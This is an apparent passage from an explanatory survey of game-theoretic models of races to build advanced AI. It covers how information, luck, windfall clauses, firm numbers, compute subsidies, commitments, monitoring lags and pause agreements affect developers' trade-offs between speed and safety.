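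In the precipice model with public capabilities, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. The left side is then almost zero, so the trailing team makes the cut if it has anything to lose from the rival's win. If the team doesn't know its rival's capability, a tiny cut changes its odds only slightly. A commenter on the post found this explanation of the information result more satisfying than the original. The commenter added that real races have few such sudden jumps in the odds, because nobody knows who will win and coming second can still be valuable. If that is right, letting teams know more about each other may do little harm.

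### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested this idea by adding luck to the precipice model. Their two players are states, and each wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the state's score minus its rival's and m is what they call decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.3 wins 65 percent of the time when m is 2 and 95 percent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, and Emery-Xu and colleagues get back the precipice formula, Δ/e.

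Luck matters most when the race is close. In the precipice model, two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions, so disaster is certain. If there is luck, the same weighing of gain against cost gives two level states a safety level of

s = 2/(me)

or total safety if this is above 1. At e = 1, that means total safety when m is 2, a 50 percent chance of disaster when m is 4, and an 80 percent chance when m is 10.

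So the effect of public knowledge depends on m. States that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while states that learn they are close cut corners only if doing so is likely to decide the race. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches 6, and more dangerous beyond that. At m = 6, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent by lowering its safety by 0.1. States that know no one's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

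No one has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb rose sharply. If AI follows this pattern, publishing capabilities helps early in the race and becomes dangerous near the finish, roughly where most takeoff scenarios are set.

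Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They offer four cases, one for each combination of close or distant rivals and public or private knowledge. In one, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the US built up quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a state that wrongly thinks it is behind may hurry, but four cases chosen to cover the four combinations can't show how often that happens. The missile case also doesn't match the model closely, since the US was mostly building copies of a weapon, while the model is about who will be first to a new technology.

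On a forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added that AI labs regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, which the precipice model would not predict. Low enmity between labs or safety work that pays for itself could also explain this. The three researchers also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### Does the stag hunt survive?

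The precipice model is also relevant to whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. As the example with e = 0.2 showed, it already allows a catastrophe to do more harm than winning is worth, although Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance of their own model. They also use the same formula for luck as Emery-Xu and colleagues. If C is the harm from a catastrophe and W is the winner's advantage, both measured against the value of a safe win, their payoffs match those in the model with luck when e = W/(1 + C).

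In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can only race or pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let states choose any level of safety, and proved that when capabilities are public, there is always exactly one equilibrium, so a stag hunt, which needs two, can't occur.

The earlier case of two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little luck (m = 10) was a stag hunt when C was between about 1.6 and 8.9, with two possible outcomes depending on whether each state feared the other's choice. If the states can choose any safety level, each value of C has only one outcome. They choose total safety when C is 4 or more, a safety level of 0.8 when C is 3, and lower levels when C is below 3.

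A two-option choice is plausible for a moratorium, which a country either adopts or doesn't. A company setting a testing budget has many more options, so the model with a free choice of safety level seems a better guide there. In that model, the danger rises and falls smoothly instead of jumping between two outcomes.

### What the teams cannot do

In the precipice model, a team chooses its safety level only once. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that a lab might sharply increase its safety effort if its leaders came to believe their work threatened humanity. Learning about their own progress could then make teams safer, the opposite of the paper's result. This objection weakens the claim about knowing one's own capability more than the claim about knowing a rival's. What teams know about a rival can also change during a race. Fudenberg and Koh study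 a case in which a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

Every team in the model also has the same enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax a similar assumption by letting some states mind a disaster less than others, and suggest that autocracies might be such states. A careful state then takes more risks against a careless rival than against another careful one. The suggestion about autocracies draws on research into wartime casualties, so applying it to AI is a guess.

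The assumption that capabilities are independent and evenly spread probably makes public knowledge look safer than it is. Public knowledge is dangerous when the race is close, and leading AI labs are likely to be closer in capability than random draws would be, because they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff.

Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the danger depends partly on the loser's safety, as it would if a trailing state ran risky tests. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, because some of it goes to the rival when the rival wins. If the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, e is 0.9 and no state knows any capability, even its own, states that were already cutting corners choose 55 percent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's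 mattered. When states know their own capability, the weaker ones become more careful, because their safety now matters even if they lose, but this doesn't make up for the carelessness of the others.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to donate a large share of its AI profits to good causes if those profits become extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the precipice model and finds that it could also make the race safer.

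Suppose every firm pledges a share τ of the prize. Let d measure how much a firm minds giving money away: at d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The winner's prize is now worth 1 − τd, and the losers get something too, because they also value the donations. The firms behave as they would in the original model with a lower enmity:

new enmity = e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

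Without a clause, a leader that is 0.25 points ahead, with e = 0.5 and public capabilities, has a safety level of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.5. If d is 0.3, a pledge of 59 percent halves enmity, which makes the leader totally safe. The leader's payoff rises to 0.82 because ending the danger is worth more to it than the donated money, and the follower's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.62.

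Firms can also sign before anyone knows who is ahead. With two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, each expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge everything, enmity disappears, both are totally safe, and each expects 1 − d, so both gain if d is below about 0.42. At e = 1, the race is more dangerous and both gain if d is below about 0.71, so firms have more reason to sign when the danger is greater. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit from the added safety without signing.

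They also argue, less convincingly, that firms would rarely want to leave after learning each other's capabilities. In their standard case, with two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the leader is at least half a point ahead 56 percent of the time. In those cases it would be totally safe without the clause, and it would gain by leaving and keeping its profits. Bova and colleagues also cite O'Keefe and colleagues' point that a firm that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

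## Adding resources and the number of firms

In the precipice model, a team trades safety for speed, but neither draws on a limited budget. Real developers have to divide limited resources between the two, since a chip running safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this constraint. Each firm decides once how to split scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. The paper then examines how the danger depends on the number of firms and on the resources each one has.

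### Splitting a fixed pool

The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. It is simpler than the economists' own model, but it reproduces their main results.

Several equal firms each divide a budget between speed and safety. A firm's chance of reaching AGI first is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If it wins, its risk of causing doom is half the share of its budget spent on speed, so a firm that spends 40 percent on speed has a 20 percent risk. If the winner's AGI is safe, the winner gets 100 and the other firms get 0. If it causes doom, every firm loses 100.

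Suppose one of n firms spends 1 percent more on speed. Its chance of winning goes up by (n − 1)/n percent, which is 0.5 percent with two firms and 0.8 percent with five. A firm with four rivals gains more because almost all of its extra wins come at the expense of others. Each extra win is worth 100 if the AGI is safe, which has probability 1 − p, where p is the risk. On the other side, the firm's own risk also goes up by 1 percent, and doom instead of a safe win costs it 200. Both effects are proportional to the firm's chance of winning, so that chance cancels out. Firms stop adding speed when

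((n − 1)/n) × (1 − p) × 100 = p × 200

Economists call this a first-order condition. Solving it gives p = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Risk of doom | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 57% | 29% | −14 |

If the industry has 100 units of compute in total, two firms together put 40 into speed, while five firms put in 57. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, in their model, dividing a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

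The result is less clear when each new lab brings its own compute, as in Gan's takeoff model. If each lab also adds its own danger, labs may put a smaller share of their compute into capability research as their number grows. Total danger still rose with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which covered one to five labs.

Safety compute can also come out of the share that serves customers. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this doesn't delay capability. In the paper's main scenario, a regulator who makes customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. But the lab in this model has no rivals, and its compute grows at the same rate whatever it earns. A real lab that turned customers away would have less money for chips.

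### The critical market size

With five firms in the illustration, each has a 14.3 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 28.6 percent chance of doom, so it expects to lose about 14. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm gains by leaving, because the other four would still race. The risk of doom would then be 27 percent, and the firm that left would expect to lose 27 instead of 14.

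Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this begins the critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI, while above it they race even though AGI has a negative expected value. In an interview with the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said that doom would hit firms whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's suicide region traps countries in a similar way, but that trap depends on what the system is worth rather than on how many firms are racing.

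In the illustration, the critical size is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from doom. When both are 100, it is three firms. If doom is ten times as bad as winning is good, it is 2.1, so a market with three firms exceeds it. The same market can therefore be below the critical size if firms count only their own lost profits, and above it if their owners also fear for their lives. The economists also use this result to explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. That explanation is reasonable, although leaders who think they would be safer winners than their rivals would act the same way.

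### More resources for each firm

So far, the size of a firm's budget has made no difference to the risk. A firm with twice as much to spend doubles both its speed and its safety. Budget size does affect the risk if firms care about when AGI arrives. Suppose they discount the future by 10 percent a year, and the industry would reach AGI in two years on average if firms spent their whole budgets on speed.

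| Firms | Risk of doom | Average wait for AGI | Risk with doubled budgets | Wait with doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 21.4% | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 25.0% | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 years | 27.8% | 1.8 years |

Bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk with two firms and raise it with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report the same reversal at the critical number of firms. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so impatience makes firms spend extra on speed. Bigger budgets shorten the wait, so impatience matters less and firms can spend more on safety. With five firms, AGI is a loss on average, so firms want to delay it and spend slightly less on speed. This restraint weakens when bigger budgets bring AGI sooner.

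A limit on compute therefore improves safety when there are many firms but reduces it when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and new capability.

In the illustration, though, doubling the budgets changes the risk by less than one percentage point and roughly halves the wait. A limit on compute would mostly cause delay, which doesn't improve safety here because the risk depends only on how firms split their budgets. In Gan's takeoff model, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute and continues over time, so delay alone can lower the risk. Any assessment of a compute limit therefore depends on which of these assumptions it makes.

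### Compute prices and subsidies

Governments can also influence developers through the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each firm buy as much compute as it wants and split it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its level of safety, meaning the odds that it causes no disaster, is

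safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

and its performance is B × (performance compute)^β. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how much extra compute helps. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

A firm that multiplies both kinds of compute by c multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, four times the compute halves the odds of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5 instead, it improves those odds by about 40 percent. Since firms buy less compute when it costs more, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a race between equal firms safer only if θ is greater than α/β. In their model, the effect of a general reduction in compute therefore depends on whether danger grows faster than safety work can keep up, which can't be determined from the number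 of firms. They solved the game by computer for many parameter values and describe their findings as robust observations, not proofs.

As a subsidy makes one firm's compute cheaper, safety at first tends to fall, unless θ is low. With a big enough subsidy, the other firms can hardly compete, so the favoured firm can spend freely on safety and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes a fixed prize. It no longer strictly holds if a firm also gains from better performance when it has no competition.

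The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on which firm gets it. When capable systems are much harder to make safe, subsidizing the firm that already performs better is usually safer than subsidizing the weaker one, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader. When θ is very high, it is best to give no subsidy. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious firm is the better choice if it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy may make the competitor reduce its safety effort by more than the careful firm can make up for.

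These subsidies lower the price of all compute, so a firm can use them for either purpose. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts given only to firms that commit to a certain level of safety.

### When one firm commits to going slower

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer pace also slows its rivals. In the two-firm illustration without discounting, if firm A commits to spending 25 percent on speed instead of 40, firm B's best reply drops from 40 to 34 percent, and the risk of doom falls from 20 to 15 percent. B slows down because it is now more likely to win, and so bears more of the consequences of its own carelessness, and because losing to a careful A is less dangerous.

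A's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and B's from 20 to 33. Both firms gain from the commitment, but each would rather the other made it. Once B has slowed down, A could raise its payoff further, to 25, by going back up to about 37 percent. B has no reason to slow down unless something stops A from doing that.

Rivals respond less to one firm's slowdown when there are more firms. When A cuts its speed spending by 10 points, a single rival cuts its own by about 4, but each of four rivals cuts by only about 1. In Gan's race model, rivals may even speed up. When one lab slows, its rivals' odds improve, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. But while a lab's odds are below one half, better odds also make each extra month of lead worth more. With two labs, the first effect is always stronger, so the rival slows too. With three, a small cut by one lab slows the others only if the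 prize is more than three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times that amount.

Binding commitments are hard to find in practice. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it later disbanded its Superalignment team. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes as a set of safety controls and audits with no penalties and no limit on speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run. Outsiders could check some promises by measuring how much compute a lab uses, but they would find it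 harder to tell safety research from capability research.

A rule that binds every firm removes the need to trust anyone's promise. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may ask for such rules out of self-interest, since shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up with competitors.

### A cautious public developer

A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can improve outcomes by offering a safer path to AGI and making private competitors more cautious.

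In the illustration, a public developer reduces risk most when it joins a crowded market or replaces a private firm. Suppose it has the same budget as each private firm and always spends 20 percent of it on speed. If it joins five private firms, the risk falls from 28.6 to 27.3 percent, and the private firms become very slightly more careful. If it joins only two, they raise their speed spending from 40 to 44 percent because they have another rival, and the risk stays at about 20 percent. If it replaces one of three private firms, which a government could arrange by buying a developer and slowing it down, the risk falls from 25 to 20 percent.

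### The argument over consolidation

Having fewer firms reduces the pressure to hurry. If the five firms in the illustration merged into two and kept the same total budget, the risk would fall from 29 to 20 percent, and AGI would take about 43 percent longer to arrive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

This is nearly the opposite of what Polborn, one of the three economists, had found a year earlier. In an example where the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from catastrophe, and a 1 percent stronger system improves its owner's odds against a rival by 3 percent, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7 percent risk of catastrophe with two competitors and 4.5 percent with five. Merging five firms into two would raise the risk in this example, and only merging them all into one would end the race.

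The models give different results because in Polborn's a careless firm can cause a catastrophe even if it loses the race, whereas in the illustration its carelessness matters only if it wins. Adding firms reduces the gain from speed in both models, but in the illustration it also reduces the danger that a firm's carelessness poses to the firm itself. Consolidation short of a monopoly is therefore a good idea if the first system determines the outcome, but a bad one if every competitor's system can cause a catastrophe.

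Both models also leave out the harms of concentration. Doom is the only bad outcome they share, so a company that builds a safe AGI and controls it alone counts as a success. Citizens might disagree, particularly if the company answered to nobody or worked closely with one government. With fewer suppliers, customers would probably pay more, and a flaw in one company's system would affect more of the economy. *Our research*, a list of work by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes advice that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

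Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits. A regulator who relied on the critical market size would have to decide which firms may stay, and those firms would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger from newcomers.

Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that depend on a common provider and compete with each other in safety investment. Competition makes them invest more, but it also cuts the profits that pay for the investment, so more competition doesn't always increase safety. The model seems to fit everyday reliability, which customers can notice, better than loss of control over AI, which they may not see coming.

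Open source could also weaken the contest, without mergers. Gan considers an ideal form in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them forward, so each one bears the full danger that its work adds. In Gan's model, the labs slow to the pace they would choose together. Real releases are late and incomplete, which brings back part of the race. They would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out. Mergers have the same weakness, since combining American labs doesn't reduce the number of Chinese ones.

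## Letting developers respond to each other over time

In the one-shot models, a developer chooses its speed or safety once, and its rival can't respond if it later changes course. That is why firm A, in the two-firm illustration, needed something to stop it from speeding up again after firm B had slowed down. Real labs release models, delay them, and buy chips partly in response to one another, and they can change course in any month. A dynamic model lets developers build leads, catch up, stop, and react to what they see rivals do. A lab might then hold back because its own racing would lead its rival to race too. Whether this prospect deters the lab depends on how fast the rival would notice and how likely it is to respond.

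### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed. Each firm chooses when to stop and cannot restart. While at least one firm continues, the risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced the leading system is. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and the firms keep earning from what they have built. The model suits dangers that come from crossing an unknown threshold, such as the point where a system starts improving itself out of control, better than dangers that come from keeping a system running.

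A little more development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, and it also risks losing all of them. A firm whose rival has already stopped should therefore stop when

growth rate of its profit from further development = hazard rate

If further work raises profits by 20 percent a year, the firm continues when the hazard is 15 percent a year and stops when it is 25 percent.

Competition distorts this choice while both firms are active. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier (the more advanced of the two technologies) ends up between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced from its starting level. The upper point is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Such a firm keeps expecting to pull ahead and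 win customers, but its rival advances just as fast, so market shares never change.

One of their examples can be put into numbers. Better technology raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year whatever its rival does. A firm that pulls ahead of an equally advanced rival gains another 50 percent a year by taking that rival's customers. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year.

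| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| A date the firms would choose jointly | 1.0 | 22% |
| Monopolist | 1.9 | 44% |
| Firm that treats its rival as frozen | 3.5 | 78% |

If the firms could choose a date together, only the 30 percent would matter, because neither can take customers from the other when both move at the same speed. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, the firms choose separately and both go to the upper point.

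Neither firm goes beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. The rival would risk more than it would gain by continuing alone. This reasoning depends on news travelling quickly and on each firm believing that the other will act sensibly.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, neither firm wants to go first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium even though both firms would rather stop together. With a constant hazard λ, the average delay at which this begins is

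(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

where α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's, and r is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh use λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, the critical delay is 15 years. Confirming that a lab has really stopped might take months, but hardly 15 years, so slow news alone is a weak explanation for an endless race.

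Slow news still does some harm. Each firm would like to stop second and hold a small lead until it confirms that its rival has stopped, so both carry on for too long. When news travels fast enough, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary would behave this way. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas give these results:

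| Belief that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together or race, but neither will stop first |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay, and two willing firms seldom race forever |

At even odds, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. The thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that catastrophe occurs within a year 63 percent of the time. If the hazard is 0.55, just above the profit growth rate of 0.5, the middle zone disappears and firms always race when their belief is below 44 percent. Trust therefore matters most when the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from progress.

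Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make stopping harder before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. With a shorter delay, each would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below about seven months.

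Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after development stops. In that case, a firm stops when its profit growth equals the yearly rise in the hazard divided by (r + λ), where r is the discount rate and λ is the hazard. Its decision therefore depends on how quickly the danger is growing. Suppose the hazard is rising by 8 percentage points a year and r is 10 percent. At a hazard of 20 percent, the ratio is 0.27, so a firm whose profits grow at 20 percent stops. At a hazard of 40 percent, the ratio is 0.16, and the same firm continues because it has less of a future left to protect. This result weakens the hope that developers will stop once a situation looks bad enough.

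### Keeping pace with safety work

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, drops the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends when development does. It adds a safety line, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with. The line rises at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of a firm's full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the line. Above it, the hazard may grow with the distance from the line, and it continues even during a pause. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying on the line.

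Suppose two level firms start on the line. Safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, which is the gain from each firm's own progress minus the loss from its rival's. If both pace, profits grow by 5 percent. The discount rate is 15 percent, and the hazard above the line is constant. Each firm's expected value, in multiples of its current yearly profit, is

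Pacing: 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

Racing: 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + hazard)

Racing is worth 20 without any danger and 10 when the hazard is 5 percent. Above 5 percent, both firms are better off pacing.

Even so, they may not pace. The 10 percent net growth could combine a 30 percent gain from a firm's own progress with a 20 percent loss from its rival's. If both firms slow to the speed of the safety line, each gives up half of the net gain, or 5 percent a year. But a leader that slows alone gives up half of the 30 percent, or 15 percent a year, because its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15 percent.

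| Hazard above the line | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. When the hazard lies between them, the game resembles a stag hunt. Faster safety work raises g, which lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 2 and 6 percent, and a 10 percent hazard that was between them is now above both, so pacing is the only equilibrium. If the hazard grows with distance above the line instead of being constant, a racing equilibrium can remain no matter how fast safety advances.

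When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races to catch up while the leader waits, and once they are level, both pace. The leader accepts the loss of its lead because it expects the follower to slow down afterwards. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting provides only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for such a rival is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so a small change in what it expects would reverse the decision.

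Firms that start far above the line may not pace at all. In the worked example with a 10 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms prefer waiting only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed progress above the line. If they are further above it, safety work would take more than three years to catch up, and during that time profits would stand still and the danger would continue. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to keep if it starts early.

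Firms can also enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is credible if the hazard is below the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a racing rival. It can then support permanent pacing whenever both firms value pacing at least as much as mutual racing.

### Models that rivals cannot see

A threat to respond does little to deter a rival that can build a large lead before anyone notices. Labs often use a model internally before they release it, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag. In their model, a firm's internal capability becomes visible to its rival, and starts to generate profit and danger, only when the firm deploys it.

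In the worked example, with a lag of one year, a firm that secretly races gains half a year of full-speed progress before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if both then race. Pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough, and the maximum lag rises with the hazard. The formula gives a maximum of about one year at a hazard of 6 percent, about two years at 7 percent, and nearly six years at 10 percent. Above 15 percent, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. With a lag, though, mutual racing is a possible outcome at every level of hazard.

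Secrecy is a serious obstacle where the case for pacing is marginal. A lab might keep a model private for a few months, and at a 5.5 percent hazard the limit on the lag is six months. Firms could shorten the lag by letting an independent evaluator work inside the company and report progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example.

The assumption that a model is harmless until release is doubtful. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that cheats would face the danger before it made any profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But a disaster could also harm its rival before the rival had any chance to respond.

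### An agreement with a time limit

Governments would face a similar problem, and their time to respond could shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion initially accounts for about 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, diffusion slows to a stop as the follower gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

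Suppose both countries agree to pause, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret program could close it faster as compute grows. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

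In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries do matched safety research that each can verify, the limit is 25.5 months. The longest of these limits is about half the length of the five-year pause proposed in AI 2040.

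The months depend on assumed national payoffs, so they are a poor guide to how long a real pause would last. The mechanism is more persuasive, because growing compute shortens the response time and so limits the pause. Freezing each side's stock of chips as well would remove this source of shortening, but would require a stricter and more expensive agreement. Countries of similar strength have the least time to spare. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

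### When a laggard is dangerous

Gan's result might suggest that a wide gap is safer than a close race, and several of the static models also imply this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are nearly level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gets a more mixed result by letting states learn to use a technology safely as the race goes on.

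The two states in the model move randomly through three levels of knowledge. At each step a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the top level the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which represents enmity as in the precipice model.

In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11 percent chance of disaster, a 29 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance that nothing happens and the rival then wins. Disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's win as a loss of e. If e is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 from waiting and 0.11 + 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.47 from deploying, so the laggard deploys. If e is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 from waiting and 0.23 from deploying,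 so it waits.

If the high-enmity laggard catches up, it can deploy a system that is just as powerful but that it understands better, perhaps with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11. It also has a better chance of winning if it waits. Closing the gap can therefore make the race safer. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard instead holds back until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

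The static models differ because a small cut in safety can decide a close race in them. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, a state's chance of success depends on what it can build rather than on how far ahead it is. To decide which kind of model applies, a scenario writer has to ask whether a lab or country that is behind could still win with the system it already has. If it could, and it dreads losing, it may be most reckless just before it catches up.

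Partial safety improvements can increase the total danger in this model too. In one example, with e at 0.3, both states avoid deploying their most powerful version if it carries more than a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, they deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the total danger, because both states would start deploying the version they had been holding back. Where enmity is high, states are more likely to be deploying their riskiest versions already, in which case safer technology reduces the danger.

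Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders could sometimes reduce the danger by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They prefer reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model. In Gan's calibration, a monthly ceiling on only the leader's risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at high capability.

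### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out

A leader could instead use a pact to give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for a promise of civilian nuclear technology.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both go back to racing. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing any research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

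The pact may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers trying to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so secure in its lead that it has little reason to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When ordinary AI advances are worth less, a race is avoidable whenever the laggard is far enough behind.

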